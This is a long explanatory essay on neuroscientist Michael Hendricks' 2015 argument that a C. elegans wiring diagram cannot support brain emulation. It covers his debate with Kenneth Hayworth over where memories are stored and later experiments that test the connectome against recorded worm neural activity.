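# Michael Hendricks' argument that a connectome cannot capture a mind

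## 1986 to 2015: the mapped worm and Hendricks' argument

Michael Hendricks is a neuroscientist at McGill University who studies *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. In September 2015 he published an essay, "The False Science of Cryonics", in *MIT Technology Review*. Cryonics is the practice of storing a dead person's brain or body at very low temperature in the hope that later technology will bring the person back. One version of that hope is that scientists will map the connections between the stored brain's neurons and build a computer simulation from the map. Hendricks argued that such a map leaves out most of what a simulation needs. As evidence, he noted that biologists had had a map of the worm's nervous system for about 30 years and still could not simulate it.

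A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. Neurons connect at synapses, where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another, and at gap junctions, which are direct electrical links. Writers disagree on how much more the word "connectome" covers, and much of the later dispute depends on which sense is meant. In the narrow sense, a connectome is a wiring diagram with neurons as points and synapses as lines, sometimes with the number of synapses beside each line. In the broad sense, it is a full structural scan, meaning everything an expert could infer from detailed electron microscope images and general knowledge of cell types. Whole brain emulation simulates a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce what that brain does. Mind uploading is whole brain emulation of a particular person, with the aim of continuing that person's mind.

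Hendricks was not opposed to wiring diagrams, and he chose to study the worm because of its wiring. In CIHR's *On the Mic with Mike #9*, an interview that Canada's health research agency filmed in 2019, he explained that he had studied zebrafish for his doctorate but then found that they moved too fast and had too many neurons for him to study how circuits produce behaviour. Worms crawl slowly and have about 300 neurons, which are connected in the same way from one animal to the next.

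### What the map records

The map comes from the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. For *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) photographed consecutive thin slices of worm with an electron microscope, traced each neuron's fibre from one picture to the next, and noted where it formed a chemical synapse or a gap junction. They traced the fibres by eye. OpenWorm's *White et al. 1986*, a data guide from an open project to simulate the animal, warns that a person following a bundle of long, featureless fibres can accidentally switch from one to its neighbour.

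Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, credits the Cambridge group with the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal. The 1986 work documented the head and tail but was not quite complete. It lacked connection details for 58 motor neurons in the ventral cord, the bundle of nerve fibres that runs along the worm's belly, and did not cover the dorsal side of the midbody. Some later researchers filled the gap by assuming that the few motor neurons already traced were typical of the rest.

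Varshney, Chen and colleagues filled most of the gap in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009; final version 2011). They went back to White's micrographs and handwritten notes, took new pictures of the old slices, and added or updated more than 3,000 contacts. Their diagram covers 279 neurons, leaving out 20 in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, and three that make no synapses with other neurons. It contains 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 contacts onto muscle. They estimated that it was about 90% complete, with many gap junctions probably missing because the usual ways of preparing tissue make them hard to see. The diagram is also a composite of three worms, one of them male.

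Biologists had known most of the worm's synaptic connections for 29 years and nearly all of them for about six when Hendricks wrote, rounding up, that they had known its complete connectivity for 30. The difference matters somewhat, since a simulation that failed in 2000 may have failed because connections were missing from the map. But even a complete map would not have supplied everything a simulation needs, because electron micrographs cannot show all of it.

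Varshney and colleagues wrote the map as a table in which the entry *a*ᵢⱼ is the number of synaptic contacts from neuron *i* to neuron *j*. No entry is negative, because nobody can tell from micrographs of the worm whether a synapse excites the receiving neuron, inhibits it or modulates it. Each contact counts the same, whatever its apparent size. Where one terminal faces two neighbouring cells, the table counts both, because the micrographs do not show which of them receives the signal. It was also unknown how much a gap junction matters relative to a chemical synapse. The table therefore lacks synaptic weight and sign, meaning how strongly one neuron affects another and whether it excites or inhibits it. For one calculation, Varshney and colleagues guessed the signs from the neurotransmitter genes that each neuron expresses, and they called the guess rough. They thought that a wiring diagram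 is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient. Hendricks therefore started from a view that was fairly common among people who worked with the map.

### The Lego robot

In 2014, Timothy Busbice, a founder of the OpenWorm project, filled in the missing numbers by assumption and tested the result in a Lego robot. According to his account in *The Robotic Worm* (O'Reilly Media, 2014), the program runs 302 times, once for each neuron. When a neuron fires, it sends each of its partners a number equal to the count of synapses between them, so a neuron with three synapses onto a partner sends it a 3.

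*details of c elgans neurorobotics* (2022), a first-person account of the same model, gives the other rules. Each neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total passes a threshold shared by all neurons, and then resets to zero. It also resets after 200 milliseconds without a message. Connections that use the transmitter GABA count as negative. A sonar sensor stimulates the worm's nose-touch neurons, sound stimulates its food-sensing neurons, and the summed commands to the left and right muscles set the speed of the wheels. The model leaves out neuropeptides, differences among receptors and among ion channels, and the distance a signal travels.

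*We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, a sceptical post from 2014, includes a footnote guessing that every connection in the robot was set to +1 or −1. Busbice's own account contradicts this. Under either description, the robot is an early and crude connectome-constrained model, a simulation that allows connections only where the map shows them and takes its other parameters from assumptions or recordings. The robot's other parameters were all assumptions.

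The robot stopped and backed away from obstacles, and it rolled forward when something triggered its food sensor. Busbice had asked whether wiring alone, without the biology inside the cells, gives rise to behaviour, and took the result as a "resounding yes, at least for simpler animals". The press made stronger claims. Smithsonian magazine titled its article *We’ve Put a Worm’s Mind in a Lego Robot’s Body*, and Allen wrote of a "digital clone" of the animal's mind in *Mind of a Worm Uploaded to a LEGO Robot*.

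The wiring was partly responsible for the robot's behaviour. *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2023) reports a test of Busbice's model on two wheeled vehicles. The researchers gave every neuron a threshold of 30 and let the vehicles roam a room full of obstacles. Then they shuffled the connectome, keeping the number of connections per neuron and the overall spread of weights. Every shuffled version lost the behaviour. With the real wiring, any threshold between 10 and 100 gave much the same result. For actions this coarse, the pattern of connections matters much more than the exact threshold.

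Backing away from a wall is a weak test, however. Worms can also learn to associate a temperature with food and then seek it out. *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* points out that they do this without growing new neurons or connections, so something that the diagram does not record must change. The robot's weights were fixed and did not come from any individual worm. As a better test, the post proposes training one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and another group in the opposite way, scanning both, and checking whether the simulated worms differ as the living ones did. This test could not have been applied to Busbice's robot because it held one generic map.

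Hendricks brought up the robot himself soon after the essay appeared, in a comment beneath *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, a rebuttal by another neuroscientist. He recalled "a flood of" coverage about a successfully uploaded worm as an example of the enthusiasm he had wanted to push back against. He also described the model's parameters as largely random. That is unfair, because the program took its weights from synapse counts, but he was right to call the model only loosely faithful to the animal.

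### The essay, step by step

Business Insider's *The industry that froze a 23-year-old woman's head is peddling 'snake oil'* (2015) traces the essay to a *New York Times* story about a young woman who died of cancer and whose brain the cryonics company Alcor preserved. LabCritics' *Dr. Hendricks Scientific Manifesto Against Cryonics* groups Hendricks' doubts into three: nobody knows what information is needed to replicate a mind, nobody knows whether a frozen brain retains it, and a simulation would not be the same person anyway. Cryonics advocates can answer, as Biostasis' *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* does, that the more conservative plan is to repair the original brain, with no simulation involved. That answer may help the case for cryonics, but it doesn't support the claim that a connectome can capture a mind.

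Hendricks begins his argument about the connectome with the worm, which he calls "by far the best-described animal in all of biology" in the text that Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics* reprinted. Biologists know its genes, its thousand or so cells and the connections of its 302 neurons. He argues that if they could upload or even roughly simulate any brain, it should be this one. Yet the map of those connections, he writes, lacks most of the information that a simulation would need. He concludes that "brain activity cannot be inferred from synaptic neuroanatomy."

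Taken alone, this argument from failure depends on the assumption that the failure has no other cause. One possible cause is a lack of money. Readers of *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* pointed to NemaLoad, a project to stimulate and record worm neurons with light, whose founder said a million dollars of seed funding would have kept it going. Hayworth argued for another possible cause, a lack of general knowledge about worm neurons.

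Hendricks also explains why a connectome is not enough, and his explanation does not depend on any attempt to simulate a worm. Synapses are made of thousands of proteins and specialised lipids, and they come in many varieties. What they do depends on their exact composition and that of the surrounding membrane. Hendricks writes that the presence of a synapse shows that one neuron may affect another, but reveals "little or nothing about the nature of this relationship". This is too strong for some well-studied cells, where a biologist who recognises the cell type can often say whether its synapses excite or inhibit. For a worm diagram of points and lines, though, it is close to what Varshney and colleagues had already conceded about their own table.

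He adds, in a passage quoted by Business Insider, that the same set of connections "can function very differently" depending on the mix of signals present at the time. This is neuromodulation, chemical signalling that changes how neurons and synapses respond, often over seconds to hours. LabCritics reports a further point, that some chemical communication does not pass through recognisable brain structures. Neuroscientists call this extrasynaptic signalling. Molecules diffuse from one neuron to another without a synapse, so no line in the wiring diagram represents this signalling.

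Hendricks then turns to engrams, the physical traces of memories in the nervous system. He holds that they consist of chemical modifications, states of gene regulation, and the placement of molecular complexes within cells. He denies that these are "details that average out in a large nervous system". On his account they cannot average out, because they make one person's memories different from another's. This answers the objection that the particulars of each neuron matter in a worm, which has few neurons, but cancel in a human brain, where many neurons share each job, much as the motions of single molecules cancel in the pressure of a gas.

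This is the boldest and least supported step. In *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?*, Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who supports cryonics, complains that the essay cites nothing. Merkle wrote to Hendricks several times asking for references on the preservation of these features, and eventually received a link to the Brain Preservation Foundation, Hayworth's own organisation. Magazine essays seldom carry references, so the complaint proves little about who is right, but readers have to take the claim about engrams on trust. *In Defense of Cryonics* (2015), a blog reply from the same week, raises a more substantial difficulty. Personality survives sleep, fever, shock and psychoactive drugs, so whatever stores it must be fairly robust. That counts against storage in passing electrical or chemical activity, but much less against storage in molecular arrangements that a cell keeps up for years.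 Where memories are stored became a main issue between Hendricks and Hayworth.

Another objection was that Hendricks had attacked a straw man. A reader commenting on the forum post *MIT Technology Review - Michael Hendricks opinion on Cryonics* by Ruzeil (2015) said that few supporters of cryonics think the connectome alone is enough. The reader may be right, but Busbice had announced the year before that wiring was enough for a simple animal, and newspapers had repeated his claim.

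Hendricks' claim that a connectome is insufficient to simulate a worm still holds despite all this. In his comment to Hayworth, he wrote that simulating a worm is possible in principle and that "the connectome is not enough". The essay's closing lines call simulation "an abjectly false hope", a much stronger claim than the argument about connectomes can support by itself.

The statement that a connectome leaves out weights, neuromodulation and behaviour is only a loose summary of Hendricks' essay. A weight is a single number, whereas Hendricks writes about molecular composition, which may take many numbers to describe. The essay does cover neuromodulation in substance. Behaviour is what a simulation should produce, not an ingredient that the map omits, and the essay's central sentence is about brain activity. The summary also leaves out the engram, without which the essay would have had little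 relevance to somebody hoping to preserve a person.

### Three neurons, one diagram

A small circuit, which is not Hendricks' own, makes the central claim concrete. Neuron A excites neuron B with weight 0.5 and neuron C with weight 1. Neuron C also contacts B, with an unknown weight *w*. Suppose that each neuron's steady activity is simply the weighted sum of its inputs, and hold A at 1. Then

C = 1 × A = 1

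B = 0.5 × A + *w* × C = 0.5 + *w*

If *w* is 0.5, B settles at 1. If *w* is −0.5, the two routes cancel and B settles at 0, as though A had no connection to it. If *w* is −1, B settles at −0.5, below its resting level. The wiring diagram has the same three points and three arrows each time. Even with the sign of *w*, the diagram would not be enough to predict B's level, because −0.5 and −1 are both inhibitory but lead to different levels.

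The example understates the diagram's limits because it treats two of the three weights as known. It also keeps *w* constant. Neuromodulation could change *w* in the same animal within an hour, which would change B's response to A without any change in the wiring.

The diagram is still useful because it rules out any other synaptic route from A to B and suggests the experiment that would find *w*. If researchers silence C, B returns to 0.5, and the size and direction of the change give the missing weight. But the experiment needs a living circuit, and researchers did not measure signal flow across most of the worm's brain until some years after the essay.

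### One cell, several signals

The circuit above assumes that each neuron has one level of activity at a time, but Hendricks had already published evidence against this. Hendricks, Ha and colleagues studied a pair of neurons called RIA in *Compartmentalized calcium dynamics in a C. elegans interneuron encode head movement* (*Nature*, 2012). These are interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons. They receive input from the worm's sensory pathways and connect in both directions with the motor neurons that bend the head.

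Hendricks and colleagues used calcium imaging. Calcium inside a neuron rises and falls with its activity, so a fluorescent calcium sensor let them follow activity under a microscope in separate parts of a single fibre. The RIA fibre has a ventral and a dorsal segment, and each had its own local calcium signals. Signals in one segment accompanied head bends towards the belly, and signals in the other accompanied bends towards the back. Sensory input produced a synchronised signal throughout the fibre, which added to the local signals. The team traced the local signals to acetylcholine released by the head motor neurons. Acetylcholine acts on a receptor called GAR-3, which triggers the release of calcium from stores inside the cell.

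A wiring diagram represents RIA as one point on each side of the body, and a simulation built on it gives each point one value. If activity in the ventral segment rises by 1 while activity in the dorsal segment falls by 1, the single value, their sum, stays at 0. The simulated neuron shows no change, while the real one responds to a turn of the head. The lost signal matters for behaviour. *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a later paper on the same neurons, reports that RIA's response to a smell depends on where the head is pointing, and that RIA's output goes to the dorsal or ventral head motor neurons accordingly. If an attractive smell disappears mid-bend, the worm pulls its head back the other way, which requires both the motor input to RIA and RIA's synaptic output.

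RIA is not the only such cell. *A GABAergic and peptidergic sleep neuron as a locomotion stop neuron* (2019) describes separate calcium signals within RIS, a neuron that can halt a crawling worm. RIS needs both GABA and a neuropeptide to do this. The separate signals and the neuropeptide's role are both hard to show in a simple diagram.

A modeller can partly fix this problem by splitting RIA into segments and giving each its own value. Electron micrographs help because they show where each synapse sits along the fibre. But they do not show GAR-3 or the calcium release that keeps the segments' signals separate, and researchers needed recordings from living worms to learn that the cell had to be split.

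## 2015 to 2025: what counts as a connectome, and where memories are stored

In a 2015 rebuttal to Hendricks, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth accepted that simulating neurons requires experiments on living ones, but denied that these had to be done on the scanned brain. He argued that the worm is hard to simulate because biologists know too little about how its types of neuron and synapse work, and that decades of experiments on other worms could fill the gap. He asked Hendricks whether a detailed scan of one worm would still fail to show that the worm had learned to avoid a smell, even if biologists knew the electrical behaviour of every cell type in the species. If Hendricks thought it would, Hayworth wanted to see the evidence.

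### Reading function from structure

Hayworth's main example was the retina, where light-sensitive cells pass signals through bipolar cells to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Some ganglion cells respond to a bright spot in the middle of their patch of the visual field, and others respond to a dark one. Hayworth argued that an expert could tell the two kinds apart from electron micrographs alone, because biologists already know what the synapses along the route do. This refutes Hendricks' most sweeping remark, about how little a synapse reveals, but it is less useful for the question of memory. Ganglion cells do much the same job in every healthy eye, so an expert can rely mostly on general knowledge of the species to interpret them, whereas memories differ between individuals.

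He also pointed to artificial neural networks that recognise objects. Copying the connection weights of such a network into another one, even imprecisely, transfers what it has learned. But engineers design these networks to store everything they learn in the weights, and the dispute is about whether brains work the same way.

Hayworth makes a better case on synaptic strength. Hendricks had written that current maps show only whether a synapse is present. In *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading*, Hayworth (2015) cited studies in which a synapse's size and other visible features correlate strongly with its strength. Much of this evidence concerns dendritic spines, small bumps on mammalian neurons that receive signals. Hayworth (2019) explains in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize* that larger spines tend to carry more receptors for the transmitter glutamate,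 and that the number of receptors is related to the strength of the synapse. Researchers can therefore use a spine's size in an image to estimate its number of receptors, which the image does not show.

Hayworth described an experiment in which researchers engineered mice so that recently enlarged spines in the motor cortex carried a light-sensitive protein. A flash of light shrank those spines, and the mice got worse at the task they had just learned but not at a control task. The enlarged spines were evidently necessary for the skill, though the experiment cannot show that they stored the whole skill.

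Hayworth also thought that a structural scan might well be enough for a successful simulation, given what neuroscientists should know by 2100 or 2200, and that failure with the worm in 2015 was no reason to rule this out. He estimated that imaging one human brain would take about 3,000 of the fastest electron microscopes ten years. He is right that a present failure is weak evidence about what will be possible in 2200. But his prediction is also so distant that most evidence can't test it, so experiments on where animals store memories are a better guide than either man's expectations.

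### Two meanings of one word

Hendricks replied in the comments beneath Hayworth's post that he did not think they disagreed about most things. He conceded that simulating a worm is possible in principle, and said that Hayworth's call for more knowledge of its cells simply repeated his own point. He also said that he had not dismissed any possible future technology, which is hard to reconcile with his essay's conclusion that simulation is a false hope. He conceded less about memory, saying he thought that engrams were probably diverse and that many could be non-structural.

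Robert McIntyre, a computer scientist, then suggested in the same thread that the two men were talking past each other. McIntyre had a stake in the debate because he and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy had developed aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the method that Hayworth's post praised. It pumps a fixative through the brain to lock proteins in place, then adds antifreeze and cools the brain to about −135 °C.

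McIntyre wrote that Hendricks used "connectome" to mean a bare wiring diagram, in which each neuron is a black box. Hayworth used it to mean a full structural scan. An expert who can recognise a neuron's type in such a scan can also tell whether its synapses are excitatory or inhibitory. McIntyre fully agreed with Hendricks that a worm cannot be simulated from a bare wiring diagram.

The three-neuron circuit from the previous section shows why the distinction matters. In that circuit, B = 0.5 + *w*, where *w* is the weight of the synapse from C to B, and the wiring diagram did not include the value of *w*. Suppose that *w* = *k* × *s*, where *s* is the size of the synapse in the images and *k* is the strength per unit of size, which biologists have measured in other animals. Let *k* be −0.5. If *s* is 1, *w* is −0.5 and B settles at 0. If *s* is 2, *w* is −1 and B settles at −0.5. The wiring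 diagram is the same in both cases, but the full structural scan distinguishes them because it includes the size of the synapse.

Next, suppose that learning has moved receptors into the synapse in one animal, doubling *k* to −1, while *s* has stayed at 1. The true level of B is −0.5, but a modeller who uses the standard value of *k* will predict 0. To predict B correctly, the modeller needs to know the state of this particular synapse as well as what synapses of its type can do.

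So McIntyre's distinction resolves the dispute over whether a connectome is enough to simulate a worm's general behaviour, at least in principle. It leaves open whether two brains with different memories could look identical in a full structural scan. McIntyre saw this and asked Hendricks which details could be missing from both the micrographs and general knowledge of the animal. Hendricks did not answer in the thread, but he had mentioned a possible example in his earlier comment.

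### A memory in the position of a molecule

The candidate was a form of taste learning that Ohno, Kato and colleagues (2014) studied in *Role of synaptic phosphatidylinositol 3-kinase in a behavioral learning response*. Worms seek out the salt concentration at which they have fed and avoid one at which they have starved. In a follow-up, Ohno, Komachiya and Iino (2025) tested this learning by keeping worms without food at one concentration for four hours, then letting them crawl on a plate where the salt varied from one end to the other. They counted how many worms settled near the training concentration.

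Ohno, Kato and colleagues found that the training moves DAF-2c, a variant of the insulin receptor, from the cell body of a taste neuron to the region where the neuron forms synapses. The worms cannot learn without this movement. The team then used light to switch on PI3K, an enzyme that the receptor's signal depends on. Doing this in the synaptic region made worms avoid a taste that had attracted them, as though they had been trained. Doing it elsewhere in the cell did not. The 2025 follow-up found that a link to a motor protein, which had seemed essential for moving the receptor, has a backup. This changed the account of how the receptor travels, but not the finding that it does.

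This example supports Hendricks' argument because a standard electron micrograph does not show which receptor variant sits where, and knowing that DAF-2c can move in this neuron is not enough to tell whether it has moved in a given worm. Later work strengthens the example a little. Tomioka, Jang and Iino (2022), in *DAF-2c signaling promotes taste avoidance after starvation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that starvation training makes certain neurons respond more to salt. These neurons release an insulin-like molecule that may keep the receptor active. If so, part of the memory is a continuing exchange of signals, which would stop when the animal died.

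Hendricks qualified the example, saying that he would have to reread the paper and that, as far as he knew, nobody had checked with an electron microscope whether the synapses changed too. If the synapses did change, a scan could reveal the learning without showing the receptor.

Other worm memories do change synapses. In *Anatomical restructuring of a lateralized neural circuit during associative learning*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained worms to associate salt with food, not with starvation. According to Montefiore Einstein's *Restructuring Brain Circuits* (2023), worms that learned to link food with low salt had more synapses on the left side of a salt-sensing circuit, and those that learned to link it with high salt had more on the right. The differences between worms predicted which salt concentrations they preferred. An insulin-like molecule triggered the new synapses, so molecular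 signals of the general kind Hendricks cited can leave a structural trace.

*Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses* comes closer to Hayworth's test case. When worms trained on an odour in spaced sessions and then slept, they formed a long-term memory of it, and the inhibitory connections between their smell neurons and a pair of interneurons diminished. Both changes required sleep as well as training.

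None of this shows that Ohno's starvation memory is visible. Tang and colleagues located synapses with fluorescent markers, which show chosen connections in many animals, but in less detail than an electron micrograph. *Toolkits for detailed and high-throughput interrogation of synapses in C. elegans*, from January 2024, explains that electron microscopy of worms is so laborious that samples remain small, and that biologists still know little about what alters the animal's connections. It seems that nobody has yet done the check that Hendricks said was missing.

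*Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) reports an electron microscopy reconstruction of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The researchers had labelled neurons that were active while mice learned an association. The labelled neurons had no strong preference for connecting with one another, which does not fit well with the simple idea that a memory is a group of cells wired together. They did have more terminals that contacted several partners at once, and some of their synapses had scaled up. A full structural scan would therefore capture changes that a wiring diagram alone would partly miss. However, the researchers knew from the labels which cells to examine, and finding a trace of learning is much easier than working out what an animal learned.

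Hayworth's provisional answer in the 2019 prize document was that connections and spine sizes hold memories, but Hayworth called the evidence compelling but "nowhere near sufficient" to prove it. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, likewise found that most studies support a role for synapses but that the question remained unsettled. If memories prove unreadable from structure, Hayworth wrote, scientists will need scans that also label the crucial molecules. Hendricks would then be right about what a simulation requires, though people could still preserve brains in the hope of labelling the molecules later. According to Brain Inspired's *Decoding Memories*, Hayworth's group was still offering $100,000 in 2025 to anyone who could read one non-trivial memory from a map of synapses.

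### What neuroscientists believe

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on engrams or related subjects (a response rate of 12.1%), and 279 had abstracts at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience (7.3%). Only about three quarters of those who started the survey finished it.

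In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details. This seems to support Hayworth, but respondents were more divided on whether anyone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, with 45.6% agreeing and 32.1% disagreeing. That snapshot included the brain's biomolecules, so it contained more than Hayworth's electron micrographs. A majority also thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Many neuroscientists seem to believe that synaptic strengths store memories but that images of synapses would not be enough to read them.

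The survey also included probability estimates, on the assumption that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had worked perfectly.

| Question | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Could someone decode at least some memories from the preserved brain? | 41% |
| Could someone build a whole brain emulation from it, using recordings from other members of the species? | 40% |
| Could someone build one with recordings from the same animal as well? | 62% |

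The second question is close to Hayworth's proposal, and the rise to 62% suggests that many respondents doubt whether general knowledge can replace measurements of the individual. The 41% figure poorly represents a typical respondent's view, because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Engram researchers gave a lower median than the conference group (30% against 50%), but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant. The median respondent gave even odds of a first worm emulation by about 2045 and a first human emulation by about 2125.

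These figures measure opinion, and some respondents described their own answers as wild speculation. The survey team had a stake in the subject, since Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of abolishing death. However, the invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

### Selling preservation, and copying a person

Hendricks' objection to the cryonics business does not depend on where memories are stored. He told Hayworth that he had no issue with research on preserving tissue, but that it was "shady" to sell a service by invoking technology that does not exist. He compared this to selling tickets to Mars in 2015, though he considered working on a Mars colony admirable. Hayworth largely agreed, and wished that companies such as Alcor would stop offering preservation until they had shown in animals that it keeps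 the brain's fine structure intact. One reader objected that if companies wait until revival works, the people now dying will get no benefit. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof of revival, but Hayworth asked only for proof that the structure is preserved, which scientists can check with a microscope.

Merkle, who had complained that the essay gave no references, wrote that no published article gives a technical reason why cryonics cannot work. He argued that the simplest explanation is that cryonics does work under reasonable conditions. That conclusion does not follow, since scientists rarely publish refutations of procedures that nobody has shown to work. Merkle also reported a moral argument from Hendricks' emails, that people do future generations a service by getting out of the way.

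Hendricks made that argument publicly in March 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* asked him about Nectome, a company McIntyre had co-founded. Nectome planned to preserve the brains of terminally ill customers by a procedure that would kill them, and 25 people had paid refundable deposits of $10,000. In *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*, Hendricks called it "comically arrogant" to burden future generations with brain banks, and likened the people involved to "cartoon bad guys". Hayworth, who favours the technology, said McIntyre might already have crossed a line by taking deposits. The following month, MIT ended a subcontract with the company (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*).

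Hendricks and Hayworth also disagreed about whether an upload would be the same person. Hendricks argued in his essay that it would be a new person who resembles the original. Hayworth called this vitalism, the belief that living things contain something beyond physics. He imagined a man and his exact copy waking in identical rooms. Someone then picks one room at random and blows it up, and Hayworth argued that it makes no difference which. Hendricks answered that both would be equally real and conscious, and that each would still rather not be in that room, a preference that requires an instinct for self-preservation but not vitalism.

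Hendricks and Hayworth agree on more than their exchange suggests. In his later essay, Hayworth wrote that a copy of a program is that program, but also that two copies of a person would lead separate lives from then on. They disagree about whether a dying person should count the copy's life as survival, and no brain scan, however detailed, could settle that question.

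## 2021 to 2026: testing the wiring diagram against the living worm

Around 2015, biologists could record activity across much of a worm's brain, but they struggled to identify individual neurons, which made it hard to compare the recordings with the wiring diagram. In 2021, Eviatar Yemini and colleagues addressed this by engineering worms whose neurons carry fluorescent proteins in identifying combinations of colours. They recorded 21 worm heads while exposing the animals to salt and two odours, then compared how closely the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated with the number of contacts between them. The number of chemical synapses accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in these correlations, and the number of gap junctions for 2.8%.

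According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, some neuroscientists could not believe the result, while others, as Yemini put it, saw "a natural distinction between hardware and software". A year later, Manuel Zimmer's group at the University of Vienna found much the same in the spontaneous activity of worms. The Simons Foundation's *New Efforts to Relate Brain Structure and Function Reveal Surprising Properties* (2022) reports that chemical synapses were poor predictors of which neurons were active together, gap junctions were slightly better, and the number of synapses made no difference. Shared input from a third neuron mattered more.

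This is weaker evidence against the wiring diagram than it seems, because correlated activity doesn't require a direct synapse, and a synapse doesn't guarantee correlated activity. The activity of two neurons with a shared input can rise and fall together without any synapse between them. In the earlier three-neuron example, A has a synapse onto B but may leave B's activity unchanged. A correlation reflects every route between two neurons, including those that a count of the synapses between them leaves out. A fairer test would activate one neuron, record which others respond, and compare those responses with a simulation that includes every route.

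### An atlas of signals

Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton ran that test. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms in which every neuron carries a calcium sensor and a protein that activates the cell when exposed to light. They immobilised 113 worms with a drug and plastic beads. Every 30 seconds they stimulated a single neuron with a laser pulse of about half a second and recorded the activity of the other neurons in the head. In all, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, counting A to B separately from B to A.

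They judged 1,310 pairs, about 6%, to be functionally connected, meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second by any route. (In their preprint, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) gave slightly different counts, 23,427 and 1,314.) Many of the other 94% were left unclassified, because the team used a separate test to identify functionally non-connected pairs and these pairs passed neither test.

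Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, and the likelihood fell as the number of wiring steps between them grew. Yet a large fraction of the directly wired pairs were functionally non-connected.

Randi and colleagues used a connectome-constrained model to work out what responses the wiring should produce. They set the connection weights from synapse counts averaged over four worms. They inferred whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory from the genes for transmitters and receptors, treating unclear cases as excitatory. They used values common among worm modellers for time constants and other parameters, so the model contained much more than the wiring diagram. They then activated each neuron in the simulation and compared the predicted voltage change in every other neuron, Δ*V*, with the measured change in calcium.

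The agreement, measured by *R*², was below zero. This statistic compares a model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect model has an *R*² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Because voltage and fluorescence have different units, the team multiplied Δ*V* by one adjustable number, *m*, to get the prediction. Suppose that three neurons respond with strengths 1, 2 and 3, but the model predicts a Δ*V* of 1 in the first and 0 in the other two. The best value of *m* is 1. The squared errors are then 0, 4 and 9, which total 13. Guessing the average of 2 every time gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which total 2. So *R*² = 1 − 13/2 = −5.5.

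A model can have a negative *R*² because it predicts almost no response where neurons do respond, even if the responses don't run opposite to its predictions. Randi and colleagues found large responses in pairs where the model predicted almost none. Pairs with a predicted response above 0.1 volts did tend to have larger measured responses, so the predictions contained some information, but the model failed as a simulation of how strongly neurons affect one another.

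Following Hayworth's argument, one could reply that the guessed parameters may be at fault. Randi and colleagues partly tested this by fitting the weights and signs to the measured responses, allowing only connections in the map. Agreement improved but was still poor.

They also show how easily a guess about signs can go wrong. The neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through the transmitter glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide. An expert who recognised both cells in a full structural scan but knew only about the glutamate would get the sign wrong. Once somebody has done the experiment, though, the expert can look up the answer for other worms, which is what Hayworth had in mind.

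### Signals without synapses

Randi and colleagues suspected that some of the missing responses travelled outside the wiring. They repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which impairs the release of dense-core vesicles, packets of neuropeptides and related molecules that a neuron can release away from its synapses. Many functional connections survived, but 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms were functionally non-connected in the mutants, which makes them candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling.

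Those 53 are only about 4% of the 1,310. The true share is probably higher, because the screen misses any pair that communicates both through synapses and outside them. But the anatomical model matched the mutants only somewhat better than it matched ordinary worms, and the match was still poor, so signalling from dense-core vesicles explains only part of the model's failure.

The clearest case is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. When the researchers activated it, three types of neuron (URX, ADL and AWB) responded strongly, although the model predicted no response. Their responses shrank or vanished in the mutants, and all three types have receptors for peptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to them rely on single synapses that appear in only one of the four mapped worms.

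Hendricks had described chemical signals mainly as changing how a circuit works. Here they also raised another neuron's activity within seconds, as synapses do.

The same month, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) published a map of where such signals could go, in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. They started from a laboratory screen of which neuropeptides activate which receptors, and kept 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene that worked at low concentrations. They used gene-expression data to find the neurons that make each peptide and each receptor. They drew a connection wherever one neuron makes a peptide, another has its receptor, and the two are close enough under an assumed limit on how far peptides diffuse.

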